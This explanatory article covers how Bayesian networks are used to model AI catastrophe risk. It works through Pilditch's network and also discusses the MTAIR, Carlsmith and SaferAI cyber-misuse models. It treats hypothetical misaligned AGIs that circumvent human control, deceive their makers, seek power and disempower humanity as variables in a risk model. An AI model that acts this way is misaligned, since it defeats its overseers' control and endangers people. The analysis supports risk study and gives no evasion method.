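# Conditional probability estimates in Bayesian network models of AI risk: how they are elicited, read and tested

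## Bayesian networks and their use in modelling AI risk

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows between them, plus a table of probabilities for each variable. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised the method, and people have since applied it to medical diagnosis, fault detection, actuarial work and intelligence analysis (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). Since at least 2021, a handful of research groups have used it, or proposed using it, to model risks from AI. They start with a question that nobody can answer directly, such as whether an AI system whose goals differ from those its makers intended will cause a catastrophe. They break it into smaller questions, put a probability on each, and calculate what those probabilities jointly imply.

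Most of the component probabilities in a Bayesian network are conditional, meaning that each is the chance of one thing given that certain other things are true. For AI risk, there is rarely enough past data to calculate them, so a person or, more recently, a language model has to estimate them by judgement. The calculation that combines them is easy, but its result is only as reliable as those judgements.

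### Variables, tables and a two-proposition example

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false, such as "someone will have built an artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070". AGI here means, roughly, a system with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. A variable is anything that can be in one of several states, so a proposition is a variable with two states. An arrow from A (the parent) to B (the child) means that the probability of B depends on the state of A. Modellers usually draw arrows from cause to effect, though mathematically the parent only has to carry information about the child.

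A proposition with no parents needs one number, its prior. A child needs a conditional probability table, with a row for each combination of its parents' states. Each number in the table is called an entry.

In 2022 Toby Pilditch, a specialist in modelling inference problems, published a network for the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI and introduced the method with a toy example. Its parent node is "an AGI is feasible", meaning technically possible and affordable, and its child node is "someone builds it". Pilditch chose the figures only for illustration.

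| Is an AGI feasible? | P(built) | P(not built) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (prior: 30%) | 80% | 20% |
| No (70%) | 0% | 100% |

To find the probability that someone builds an AGI, weight each row by how likely that row is:

P(built) = P(built | feasible) × P(feasible) + P(built | not feasible) × P(not feasible)
= 80% × 30% + 0% × 70% = 24%

The 24% is an unconditional probability, averaged over everything else in the model, whereas the 80% is a table entry that applies only if AGI is feasible. Quoting the 80% as the chance of AGI overstates the model's estimate more than threefold.

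The same weighting works for a network of any size. Write x1, ..., xn for one particular combination of states of the n variables. The probability of that combination is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(x1, ..., xn) = product, over all i, of P(xi | parents of xi)

The factor for a variable without parents is its prior. In the toy case, the combination "feasible and built" has probability 30% × 80% = 24%, "feasible but not built" has 6%, "not feasible but built" has 0%, and "neither" has 70%. Adding up the combinations in which a proposition is true gives its unconditional probability. An observer can also use these four numbers to reason backwards. If they learn that nobody has built an AGI, they can rule out the combinations in which somebody did, which leaves the 6% and the 70%. The probability that an AGI was feasible then drops from 30% to 6/76, about 8%.

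The formula greatly reduces the number of probabilities a modeller has to estimate. Eleven true-or-false propositions have 2,048 possible combinations, so a modeller who made no assumptions about them would need 2,047 separate probabilities. If no proposition has more than three parents, 88 are enough. This reduction comes from conditional independence. Two variables A and B are conditionally independent given C if, once C is known, learning A does not change the probability of B. A Bayesian network rests on the assumption that each variable, given its parents, is independent of everything that is not downstream of it. A modeller who leaves out an arrow is therefore making a claim about the world, just as they do when they enter a probability in a table.

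The arrows in a Bayesian network must never form a loop, so a standard network cannot represent feedback without extensions. Jackson and colleagues list this among the method's limits. It matters for AI risk because an attack may prompt better defences, which change the next attack.

### Chains, common causes and common effects

Three arrangements of arrows make up every network.

In a chain, each step leads to the next: an AGI is feasible, someone builds it, and someone deploys it. If the only arrow into "deployed" comes from "built", then once we know that the system exists, its feasibility doesn't affect the probability that it is deployed. This assumption may be wrong. For example, the same cheap hardware that makes a system feasible may also make firms quicker to deploy it. The diagram would then need an arrow from "feasible" to "deployed", and the table for "deployed" would need more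 rows.

A common cause is one parent with several children. Suppose that a strong commercial incentive to build AGI exists with probability 50%, and that each of two laboratories starts a project with probability 90% if the incentive exists and 10% if it does not. Each laboratory then has an unconditional probability of 50% of starting. The network gives the probability that both start as 50% × 90% × 90% + 50% × 10% × 10% = 41%, whereas multiplying the two unconditional probabilities would give only 25%. The laboratories' decisions are strongly correlated for anyone who does not know whether the incentive exists, and independent for anyone who does. Likewise, the two ends of a chain are dependent until someone learns the state of the middle node.

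A common effect is one child with several parents. Pilditch extended the toy case this way, adding a 60% prior that people have a strong incentive to build an AGI:

| Feasible? | Strong incentive? | P(built) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% |
| Yes | No | 5% |
| No | Yes | 0% |
| No | No | 0% |

The unconditional probability is now 30% × 60% × 90% + 30% × 40% × 5% = 16.8%. Pilditch presents the fall from 24% to about 17% as an error caused by leaving out the incentive, but adding a parent does not by itself change the answer. The new figures imply that P(built | feasible) is 60% × 90% + 40% × 5% = 56%, whereas the smaller network had 80%. Someone who had started with 56% would have got 16.8% from the smaller network too. The answer changed because the new table reflects a different opinion about what happens when an AGI is feasible. The argument for unpacking a proposition is that it prompts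 people to notice such differences.

Learning the state of a common effect makes its parents dependent on each other, whereas learning the middle variable in a chain or a common cause makes the other two variables independent. In this network, feasibility and incentive start out independent, and the probability that an AGI is feasible is 30%. If we learn that nobody has built one, that probability falls to about 16%. If we also learn that the incentive was strong, it falls to 4%, because a weak incentive can no longer explain the lack of an AGI. If we learn instead that the incentive was weak, it rises back to 29%.

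Each additional true-or-false parent doubles the number of rows in a proposition's conditional probability table, so a proposition with five such parents needs 32 judgements and one with ten needs 1,024. Much of the skill in building these models is in keeping that number down.

### Why use networks for AI risk

Statistical methods such as regression need many past cases, and catastrophes from advanced AI have no track record. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that a Bayesian network can be built without a history of catastrophes, because the modeller identifies the conditions that would lead to one and estimates those. This is true but easy to overstate, because only some of the conditions have data behind them, such as how often people click on a fraudulent email.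 Others have no track record either, and the Berkeley group acknowledges that there may be too little data to fill in a complex network.

Disagreement among experts is the other reason to use Bayesian networks, and probably the better one. The middle 90% of the 1,321 AI researchers whose answers appear in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the risk between 0% and 70%. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023) remark in *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* that two experts may well answer the same question with 15% and 80%, a gap that would be unusual between two meteorologists forecasting rain.

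If the two experts give only their totals, 15% and 80%, they can argue only about those totals. With a network, they can compare the probabilities behind them. In the toy case, someone who puts feasibility at 30% and building at 20% if feasible arrives at 6%, and differs from Pilditch's 24% only on the probability of building. Someone who puts feasibility at 60% and building at 40% if feasible also arrives at 24%, but disagrees with Pilditch about both inputs. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) say a main reason for publishing figures they consider very uncertain is that other experts can point to the specific figures they reject.

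Martin, Chrisman and Englander give an encouraging example from another field of using a model to settle a dispute. For decades, oil companies, fishermen, environmental groups and public agencies fought over what to do with the old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After analysts introduced a model that set out the assumptions, objectives and options, 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan, and California wrote it into law. However, the parties were choosing among known options for existing structures. The same article gives a less encouraging example about AI. Superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) and AI safety specialists discussed the risk at length and agreed on many quantitative predictions about future AI, but still disagreed about the risk itself. The superforecasters seem to have distrusted long abstract arguments in general. A Bayesian network will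 not reveal that kind of doubt, because it does not concern any single entry in the network's probability tables.

Decomposition may also make the estimates worse. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post about risk models from the non-profit SaferAI, one commenter guessed that cybersecurity experts would do better if asked directly for the annual damage than if asked about dozens of technical steps. Recorded losses could eventually settle the question for cyber damage, but not for human extinction.

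### The models so far

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project produced the most ambitious of the diagrams. Its team set out to expand Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's 2019 map of the main disputes about AI alignment and turn it into a quantitative model. David Manheim opened the project's series of posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, in July 2021, and a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, followed in June 2022. The map starts with arguments by analogy (with human evolution, for example) and progress in hardware and algorithms. It then covers possible routes to high-level machine intelligence and the speed of later improvement, and ends with failures such as a misaligned system seizing power or people gradually losing control. The arrows show the flow of information, so an arrow from A to B does not necessarily mean that A causes B.

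The team drew the map in Analytica, commercial software that can store a probability at every point, and planned to fill it with experts' estimates. In the series, they published mainly the structure. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* explains that the estimates were delayed because asking for the date of high-level machine intelligence is useless if respondents mean different things by the term. The team therefore began with an exercise in which a participant sorts cards bearing AI safety terms into groups and talks through the choices. At that point they had tried it only among themselves. They also wanted to separate disputes over fundamentals, such as whether AI is aligned by default or almost no possible AIs are aligned, from disputes over quantities, such as whether there is a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2030 or a 90% chance of none before 2050.

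The 2023 model by Martin and colleagues grew out of MTAIR and added numerical probabilities. It implements the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI in Analytica, with an adjustable probability for each of the argument's six premises. Users can enter their own figures or load those of Carlsmith's reviewers, whose estimates imply a median risk of 9.15%, and can also give weight to broader considerations outside the argument. The core of the model is a single chain. Pilditch's 2022 network also has numerical probabilities, but it branches much more and takes many of its priors from earlier analyses.

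SaferAI's work of December 2025 concerns a nearer danger, criminals and states using AI for cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues built nine networks, one for each attack scenario, using estimates from cybersecurity experts and from language models playing experts. Each network starts with the hardest benchmark task an AI system can complete and ends with expected economic damage per year. Since an attack fails if any necessary step fails, they estimated each step's chance of success only for the case where the previous step had succeeded, then multiplied these probabilities. The probability tables therefore have no rows for cases where the previous step failed. This doesn't affect the overall probability of a successful attack, but they acknowledge that it means nobody can use the networks to answer arbitrary questions, such as how likely one step is to succeed given success in another. They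 also advise against relying on the exact numbers for decisions.

In the Berkeley white paper of January 2026, Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network to replace the thresholds AI companies have published for when a model's cyber abilities would call for stronger safeguards. They argue that many of these thresholds depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" and treat danger as a yes-or-no matter. The network's final variable would have states such as "low", "high" and "intolerable", so a regulator could watch the probability of "intolerable" change as evidence comes in. They think society would still have to decide where "intolerable" begins, because statistics cannot answer that question.

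The paper's example is phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into giving up passwords or money. An illustrative diagram shows the AI's command of language and email filtering as variables that influence whether an employee opens a malicious message. The paper cites an experiment in which largely automated, personalised phishing achieved a click-through rate of 54%, against 12% for traditional attacks. But it does not build a working model, because no standard method yet exists for turning results like these, or an AI system's benchmark scores, into conditional probabilities.

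## Building the tables: a complete example

Modellers mostly fill in the tables by judgement, because no standard method exists for turning evidence into conditional probabilities. The network in Toby Pilditch's *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* (2022) is small enough to show in full. It has eleven true-or-false propositions. The last is that a misaligned AGI causes an existential catastrophe, defined as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Pilditch, who claims no expertise in AI, wrote the paper for a prize competition on AI risk run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation. The figures date from October 2022. In a revised version the following spring, Pilditch warned that several of them had probably risen with the rapid development of GPT models, so they serve here to illustrate a method and not as a current forecast.

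Pilditch chose the propositions using a scheme from legal reasoning, in which a prosecutor asks whether a suspect had the means, the motive and the opportunity. For an AGI, the means is enough power to cause the catastrophe, the motive is a misaligned goal (malice is not required), and the opportunity is the ability to get around human control. AGI does not exist yet, so the network also includes propositions about whether people have an incentive to build and deploy it, and whether someone succeeds in building it.

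### Stating the propositions

A probability means little until people agree on what would make the proposition true. Decision analysts check this with the clarity test, which asks whether a clairvoyant who sees the past, present and future could say which state the variable is in. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013) applies the test to "cardiovascular status", a variable in a model of the decision to smoke. The phrase could mean blood pressure or the amount of exercise that brings on chest pain, either next year or the year after. The variable passes the test once the decision maker redefines it as the average diameter of her major coronary arteries, as shown by angiography (an X-ray of the blood vessels) one year from now.

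A variable's states must also exclude each other and cover every possibility. "True" and "false" do this automatically, while "minor damage" and "human extinction" leave out everything in between.

Several of Pilditch's propositions would fail the clarity test. The post defines an AGI as a system with "sufficient features to enable concerns" about misaligned goals and loss of control. A clairvoyant who inspected every computer on Earth in 2070 still couldn't tell which features were sufficient. "Misaligned goals" is also unclear, because if nobody builds an AGI, there are no goals to inspect. The proposition has to mean that the AGI would have misaligned goals if someone built it and put it to use. An expert who reads it as a statement about an existing machine will give a different probability.

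Two of the questions are also worded in the opposite direction from the variables they define. The post's question for "system blindness" is how likely the person deploying the AGI is to understand the system it will operate in, but the 40% given is the probability that this person does *not* understand it. An expert with the same view who answered the question as written would give 60%, which would raise the final risk estimate by about 12%. The question for "opacity" is also reversed, but this doesn't change the estimate because the answer is 50%.

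Overly precise wording, however, can exclude relevant scenarios, as Carlsmith (2021) warns in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the source of several of Pilditch's numbers. Carlsmith does not consider the premises as a whole precise enough for prediction markets, but suggests a threshold for one of them: power-seeking by AI systems causes more than $1 trillion of damage. An AI system that quietly took political control of several countries might never reach that threshold.

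The propositions also need a date. Pilditch uses 2070, the year in Carlsmith's argument. "By 2070" works well for a viable design, which will go on existing once someone has it, but less well for a power grid, which could be vulnerable in 2050 and secure by 2070. The modeller has to say whether such a proposition is about 2070 itself or any year up to it, and the post uses "by 2070" for both.

### The five priors

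Any of the propositions could have causes of its own, so the modeller has to stop adding causes at some point. Pilditch stops at five propositions, each of which gets a prior.

| Proposition | Meaning | Prior for 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Viable design | A design exists for an AGI that can plan and understands strategy | 65% |
| Feasible build | The hardware and money for an AGI are available | 65% |
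| Opacity | The implementer (whoever deploys the AGI) cannot understand its full capabilities | 50% |
| System blindness | The implementer does not understand the surrounding system well enough to spot misuse or loss of control | 40% |
| Susceptible system | The system around the AGI gives it enough "levers" to cause an existential catastrophe | 20% |

Pilditch attributes the 65% for a feasible build to analyses such as Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, and bases the 65% for a viable design on Carlsmith. The other three estimates are Pilditch's own, and the post gives reasons why each could be higher or lower. Opacity may grow because more complex systems are harder to understand, or shrink as researchers develop better tools to examine them. The world's systems may already be highly susceptible and may become more so as they grow more connected, but early accidents may lead countries to separate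 their networks. Pilditch settles on 20% for susceptibility and strongly recommends further research on it.

### Choosing the parents

Heckerman and Shachter describe a procedure for choosing parents. The modeller puts the variables in order. For each one, the modeller picks out a set of earlier variables such that, once their states are known, the remaining earlier variables give no further information about it. That set becomes its parents. In Pilditch's network, the result is as follows:

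| Child | Parents | Rows | Rows needing judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned goals | Viable design, system blindness | 4 | 2 |
| Control circumvention | Viable design, system blindness | 4 | 2 |
| Sufficient power | Viable design, susceptible system | 4 | 1 |
| Incentive | Misaligned goals, control circumvention, sufficient power, opacity | 16 | 16 |
| Build | Incentive, feasible build, viable design | 8 | 2 |
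| Catastrophe | Misaligned goals, control circumvention, sufficient power, incentive, build | 32 | 2 |
| Total | | 68 | 25 |

Including the five priors, the network needs 73 numbers, whereas eleven propositions with no assumptions about independence would need 2,047. About 30 of the 73 are judgements, namely the 25 in the last column and the priors. The network needs fewer numbers because Pilditch left out some arrows, and some of those omissions are debatable.

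For example, no arrow joins "misaligned goals" and "control circumvention", so the network assumes that, for a given design and level of system blindness, an AGI with misaligned goals is no more likely to get around human control than one with good goals. This is defensible if "control circumvention" means being able to get around control, which is how the post words the question, but much less plausible if it means actually doing so, since a system with misaligned goals has more reason to. In the extreme case where every AGI with misaligned goals also circumvented control, the final risk would be 44% higher, even if the probabilities of the two propositions were unchanged.

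Jackson and colleagues warn that structural choices like these need careful thought early on because they are difficult to revisit later. Adding an arrow to Pilditch's network means replacing the whole table for the node it points to. For example, an arrow from "misaligned goals" to "control circumvention" would double the "control circumvention" table from four rows to eight.

### Rows that logic settles

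After choosing a node's parents, the modeller lists every combination of their states and looks for rows that need no estimate. For example, nobody can build an AGI without a viable design, whatever the hardware costs and however much people want one. Pilditch enters 0% in 43 of the 68 rows for reasons like this.

Pilditch colours the entries in the post to show where they come from. Green entries follow from logic. Yellow entries draw on existing analyses, applied in a new way. Orange entries are what Pilditch calls "plausible placeholders", which experts have not yet analysed thoroughly. The colours are a good idea, because without them readers couldn't tell a guess of 80% from an 80% backed by research.

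But some of the zeros depend on more than logic. A zero follows from logic alone if the child being true would contradict the row's conditions. "A misaligned AGI causes a catastrophe, but nobody has built an AGI" is a contradiction. "An AGI has enough power to cause a catastrophe, although the system around it was not susceptible" is only unlikely on an ordinary reading, because a capable AGI might create ways to gain power that didn't exist when it was switched on. Pilditch gives this row 0% too. Changing it to 5% would raise the probability of sufficient power, given a viable design, from 20% to 24%, and the final risk by a fifth. A modeller could defend the zero by defining "susceptible" to include every system in which an AGI could gain that much power, but then the 20% prior would have to cover those cases too.

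A wrong zero is also harder to correct than a wrong 5%, because no evidence a user enters later can raise the probability of a combination set to zero.

### Rows that need judgement

The tables for misaligned goals and control circumvention contain the same numbers:

| Viable design? | System blindness? | P(misaligned goals) | P(control circumvention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 80% | 80% |
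| Yes | No | 60% | 60% |
| No | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| No | No | 0% | 0% |

Pilditch argues that the design mostly determines both dangers, but that an implementer who knows the surrounding system well can reduce them somewhat, for instance by learning from earlier partial failures or adding external failsafes. The post cites Carlsmith for the view that misalignment is highly likely, but Carlsmith gives no probability for this. Carlsmith's closest estimate is 40%, for the claim that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.

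Three of the other tables work mainly as logic gates, in which the child is impossible unless certain parents are all true. It is enough to list their non-zero rows:

| Child | Conditions | Entry | Other rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient power | Viable design and susceptible system | 100% | 3 rows at 0% |
| Build | Viable design, feasible build and incentive | 95% | 6 rows at 0% |
| Build | Viable design and feasible build, but no incentive | 50% | (as above) |
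| Catastrophe | Misaligned goals, control circumvention, sufficient power, build and incentive | 95% | 30 rows at 0% |
| Catastrophe | The same, but no incentive | 10% | (as above) |

The 50% is a compromise, because rivalry between developers or curiosity might lead someone to build an AGI even without a strong incentive, but a costly project that few people want may stall at the first serious setback. The 10% covers accidental deployment, deception by the AGI and reckless or malicious people. The network includes these cases, in which someone builds or deploys an AGI without a strong incentive, while the six premises of Carlsmith's argument, on which it draws, leave them out.

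The incentive table is the only one with no zeros. To save space, each line here combines two of its sixteen rows, one where the AGI is opaque to the implementer and one where it is transparent.

| Misaligned goals? | Control circumvention? | Sufficient power? | P(incentive) if opaque | P(incentive) if transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 80% | 1% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 80% | 1% |
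| Yes | No | Yes | 80% | 60% |
| Yes | No | No | 80% | 70% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 80% | 30% |
| No | Yes | No | 80% | 70% |
| No | No | Yes | 80% | 70% |
| No | No | No | 80% | 80% |

The starting point is Carlsmith's 80% for strong incentives to build such systems. If the AGI is opaque, the implementer cannot react to dangers they cannot see, so the incentive stays at 80% in all eight rows. Those eight entries are one judgement, and several methods use such patterns to shorten a table. If the AGI is transparent, the incentive falls as the visible dangers increase. It is 1% for an AGI the implementer knows is both misaligned and uncontrollable, since hardly anyone would want one. A misaligned AGI that people can still control might be useful, so the incentive there is 60% or 70%. Pilditch calls these figures speculative but coherent.

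One way to check a table like this is to compare rows that differ in a single parent. Here, adding a danger never increases the incentive, so the table passes, though passing shows only that the entries are consistent with each other.

### The 2070 risk by hand

The zeros make the calculation short. A catastrophe requires a viable design, a feasible build, a susceptible system, misaligned goals and control circumvention, so every combination in which any of these is false contributes nothing. The risk is therefore a product of five factors:

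P(catastrophe) = P(viable design) × P(feasible build) × P(susceptible system) × P(misaligned goals and control circumvention | viable design) × P(build and catastrophe | all of the above)

= 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.2 × 0.472 × 0.395 = about 1.58%

The first three factors are priors. Sufficient power does not need a factor of its own, because its table gives 100% when the design is viable and the system is susceptible.

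The fourth factor, 0.472, is the probability that a viable design has both misaligned goals and the ability to get around control. Both depend on system blindness, so the calculation has to treat the two cases separately before averaging:

40% × 80% × 80% + 60% × 60% × 60% = 25.6% + 21.6% = 47.2%

The fifth factor depends on the incentive. At this point the AGI has all three dangerous features, so the incentive is 80% if it is opaque and 1% if it is transparent. As each case has probability 50%, the incentive comes to 40.5%. With an incentive, someone builds the AGI with probability 95%, and catastrophe then follows with probability 95%. Without one, the figures are 50% and 10%:

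40.5% × 95% × 95% + 59.5% × 50% × 10% = 36.6% + 3.0% = 39.5% (from unrounded figures)

The 1.58% comes from a calculation using the published tables, with every number at its central value. The post's figure of 1.68% comes from a simulation that draws the uncertain inputs at random.

The same tables give a probability for every other proposition. The probability that someone builds an AGI by 2070 is about 32%. The probability of an incentive is about 66%, but 28 of those percentage points come from futures in which no viable design exists. The incentive table gives 80% in those futures because there are no dangerous features to deter anyone. These futures don't affect the risk, because the build table gives them a 0% chance of an AGI being built, but they make the 66% an overstatement of the model's estimate that people will want to build an actual AGI.

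### What the choices hide

Some of the borrowed numbers mean something different in the network. Carlsmith's 65% is the probability that building a powerful, planning, strategically aware AI system will be both possible and financially feasible by 2070. Pilditch gives 65% to a viable design and another 65% to a feasible build, and treats them as independent, so the probability of having both falls to 42%. If the probability of having both were Carlsmith's 65%, the final risk would be 2.4%. Carlsmith's figure already covers both, and cheaper computing would probably make a viable design easier to find, although Pilditch could reply that computing power and design are separate obstacles, each with its own analysis behind it.

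The 95% in the catastrophe table has a similar problem. Pilditch describes it as in line with Carlsmith's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe once someone activates a misaligned AGI. In Carlsmith's argument, 95% is the chance that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would count as an existential catastrophe, given that AI systems have already disempowered humanity. Carlsmith gives only 40% to the step before, in which power-seeking that has already done great damage goes on to disempower nearly everyone. Pilditch's row also requires the AGI to have enough power to cause a catastrophe and be able to escape control, but it doesn't require the AGI to have already disempowered humanity.

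Carlsmith's estimates had also changed by the time Pilditch used these numbers. In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith put the overall risk above 10%, up from about 5%, but gave no new figures for the premises.

Two-state variables can't represent differences of degree. A "viable design" may be barely adequate or far beyond human ability, and a more capable system would probably be better both at escaping control and at gaining power. Jackson and colleagues make the same point about cyberattacks: an AI system that is good at creating malware is probably also good at evading detection. Suppose, for illustration, that half of viable designs are modest, with a 36% chance of escaping control and no chance of gaining enough power, and that the other half are strong, with chances of 100% and 40%. The averages are 68% and 20%, the same as in Pilditch's network. But the chance that a design does both is 20%,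 whereas multiplying the averages, as the network does, gives 13.6%.

More states would capture this, but if each of the five parents of "catastrophe" had three states instead of two, the table would grow from 32 rows to 243. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that the available data justify more complex models, and thought that fine detail can give a false sense of accuracy.

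The network also has a single "implementer", though many companies and governments may be able to deploy an AGI. The 1% entry for a visibly dangerous AGI is reasonable for one careful organisation. If 20 organisations each had an independent 1% chance of wanting to deploy one anyway, the chance that at least one did would be 18%. Carlsmith stresses that the relevant actors vary widely in caution, which would make the least cautious matter most.

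Time enters the model only through the priors. Pilditch assumes that all five rise linearly to their 2070 values and keep rising afterwards, while the entries in the conditional probability tables stay fixed. For a given level of system blindness, the probability that a viable design has misaligned goals is therefore the same in 2030 as in 2100, which leaves out any progress that alignment research might make in between. Pilditch kept the entries fixed for simplicity and says they could also change over time.

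Because every prior rises over time, the risk can only go up. The increase also accelerates, with the simulated figure going from 1.68% for 2070 to 6.53% for 2100. The revised post describes the curve as derived from "base principles" rather than assumed. The acceleration does follow from the model, but only because the model multiplies several rising numbers. For example, three probabilities that each go from 10% to 20% to 30% have products of 0.1%, 0.8% and 2.7%. If researchers made AI systems easier to understand, or governments made infrastructure more secure, some of the priors would fall and the curve could flatten or turn down.

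The model also calculates each year separately, carrying nothing over from earlier years. For an AGI built in 2045, the 2070 calculation uses the susceptibility of systems in 2070 rather than in 2045. Pilditch acknowledges a related problem, that the estimate of risk given an AGI does not reflect when the AGI was built. Modellers can give each year its own variables and link them, but Jackson and colleagues point out that this greatly increases the number of estimates and the uncertainty.

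The 30 zeros in the catastrophe table limit the network to one kind of disaster. It assigns zero probability to a catastrophe from many limited AI systems that together fall short of an AGI, or from an obedient AGI in the hands of someone who wants to do harm. Carlsmith treats estimates from the six premises as lower bounds for a similar reason, and adds a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit the premises. Pilditch's published 1.68% would also be a lower bound on the risk from AI, but only if the numbers in the non-zero rows were not too high.

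## What an entry says and what it does not say

The 95% in the catastrophe table of Pilditch's network is conditional on five suppositions: someone has built an AGI, it has misaligned goals, it can get around human control, it has enough power to cause a catastrophe, and people had a strong incentive to build and deploy it. The number does not measure how likely those suppositions are. Pilditch repeats this warning several times in *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*. The warning is needed because the post gives three very different probabilities for the same catastrophe by 2070.

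| What the reader has to suppose | P(catastrophe by 2070) |
|---|---|
| All five conditions | 95% |
| Only that someone has built an AGI | 5.32% |
| Nothing | 1.68% |

These figures are consistent with each other. With every input at its central value, there is a 1.5% chance that all five conditions hold, in which case the probability of catastrophe is 95%. There is a further 1.2% chance that all of them hold except the incentive, in which case it is 10%. In every other case it is zero. The overall probability is therefore 1.58%, close to the 1.68% from Pilditch's simulation. A misaligned AGI cannot cause a catastrophe unless someone builds it, and the simulated chance that someone does is 31.55%. Multiplying this by the conditional 5.32% gives the unconditional risk of 1.68%.

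Confusing two of these numbers could have made the prize at stake in the contest Pilditch entered look $1 million larger. When Nick Beckstead announced the contest, the Future Fund put the risk at 15%, conditional on AGI by 2070. It offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved its estimate down to 7%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3%. Pilditch's 5.32% is below the 7% threshold. The 1.68% is also below the 3% threshold, but it is an estimate of a different probability.

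Even the 5.32% does not quite match the fund's question, which sets a deadline for the AGI but none for the catastrophe. If someone built an AGI in 2069 and it destroyed humanity in 2080, that would count under the fund's question but not toward Pilditch's 2070 figure. A conditional probability needs a date for the condition and another for the outcome.

### Supposing something without believing it

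Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that conditional probabilities are more basic than unconditional ones, so a person can have a probability for B given A without first having one for A. The usual textbook definition of the probability of B given A, P(A and B) / P(A), seems to rule this out. But people can know that if Joe tosses a fair coin fairly, the chance of heads is 1/2, without knowing who Joe is or having any opinion on whether he will toss a coin.

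A defender of the definition could reply that people do have a probability for Joe's toss, though a vague one, and that the ratio is 1/2 whatever the exact value of that probability. Hájek answers that having no opinion differs from having a vague one, and that checking the ratio for every possible value means using a different definition. Hájek still accepts the formula as a constraint, so the conditional probability of B given A must equal P(A and B) divided by P(A) whenever both of those probabilities exist and P(A) is not zero.

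In a Bayesian network, the modeller supplies conditional probabilities and the calculation derives joint probabilities from them, which is the order Hájek recommends. A computer security expert can therefore fill in the table for control circumvention without any view on whether a viable AGI design will exist. Even someone who is sure that it won't can fill in the table, though the ratio of the joint probability to the probability of the condition would be 0/0.

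The philosopher Frank Ramsey described this kind of supposition in a 1929 footnote, which *The probability of conditionals* (López-Astorga, Ragni and Johnson-Laird, 2021) quotes in full. He wrote that two people who argue about "If p, then q?" are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about q on that basis. He thought that if someone is sure p is false, the only question left is what follows from certain laws or hypotheses.

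### Two opposite mistakes

Someone who wants a quick estimate from Pilditch's tables might take the highest entry for each step and multiply them:

80% (misaligned goals) × 80% (control circumvention) × 100% (sufficient power) × 95% (build) × 95% (catastrophe) = 58%

This is 37 times the network's estimate. The multiplication is correct, but the 58% is only the probability of catastrophe when a viable design exists, the hardware is affordable, the AGI is opaque, the implementer doesn't understand the surrounding system, that system is susceptible, and people have a strong incentive. In the network, this combination has a probability of 1.35%. It still accounts for about half of the total risk, since 1.35% × 58% is 0.78%.

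The opposite mistake is to multiply unconditional probabilities. In the network, misaligned goals and control circumvention each have an unconditional probability of 44.2%, sufficient power has 13%, and build has 32.2%. Their product is 0.8%, but the correct probability that all four are true is 2.7%.

The gap exists mainly because all four require a viable design. Each unconditional probability already includes the 65% chance of one, so the product counts it four times instead of once. This alone makes the product too low by a factor of 3.6 (1 / 0.65³). System blindness, which makes both misaligned goals and control circumvention more likely, raises the correct answer by another 2%. Deterrence narrows the gap, because people are less keen to build an AGI they can see is dangerous. With a viable design and affordable hardware, the chance that someone builds it is 68% if it has all three dangerous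 features, against 76% on average. Together, these effects make the product too low by a factor of 3.3. If deterrence were stronger and the shared causes weaker, multiplying the unconditional probabilities would give too high an answer.

### Observing and intervening

"Given that someone has built an AGI" can mean that an observer learns somebody has built one, or that somebody steps in and makes it happen. Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, explains the difference with a garden sprinkler. The season influences both whether the sprinkler is on and whether it rains. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry and that it probably hasn't rained, but turning the sprinkler on gives them no information about the season or the rain.

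To calculate the effect of an intervention, Pearl removes the arrows into the variable that somebody has changed. Pearl writes do(xj = x') for an intervention that forces variable xj into the state x'. For every combination in which xj has that state,

P(x1, ..., xn | do(xj = x')) = product, over all i except j, of P(xi | parents of xi)

Combinations in which xj has any other state get probability zero. For the rest, the formula is the ordinary one for a Bayesian network without the factor for the forced variable.

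In Pilditch's network the two readings give different risks. Observing that someone has built an AGI gives 1.58% / 32.2% = 4.9% with the central values. The observation is evidence about the causes of building: the probabilities of a viable design and of affordable hardware rise from 65% to 100%, and the probability of a strong incentive rises from 66% to 73%. An intervention leaves all three where they were. The chance that the AGI has all three dangerous features is then 65% × 20% × 47.2% = 6.1%. For such an AGI the incentive is 40.5%, so the risk is

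6.1% × (40.5% × 95% + 59.5% × 10%) = 2.7%

It is a coincidence that this matches the 2.7% for the four propositions above.

However, this intervention is strange because it puts an AGI into the world even in the 35% of cases where no viable design exists. Nobody could do that, because having a viable design is part of building an AGI, whereas a sprinkler can run in any season. The network's tables rule out misaligned goals without a viable design, so these impossible AGIs count as harmless and lower the average.

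A more sensible intervention would be for a government to order the construction of an AGI when a viable design and the hardware already exist. The risk is then 4.2%. This is still below 4.9%, mainly because an AGI that somebody chose to build is more likely to be one that people want to deploy, and the catastrophe table gives a probability of 95% with an incentive to deploy and 10% without one.

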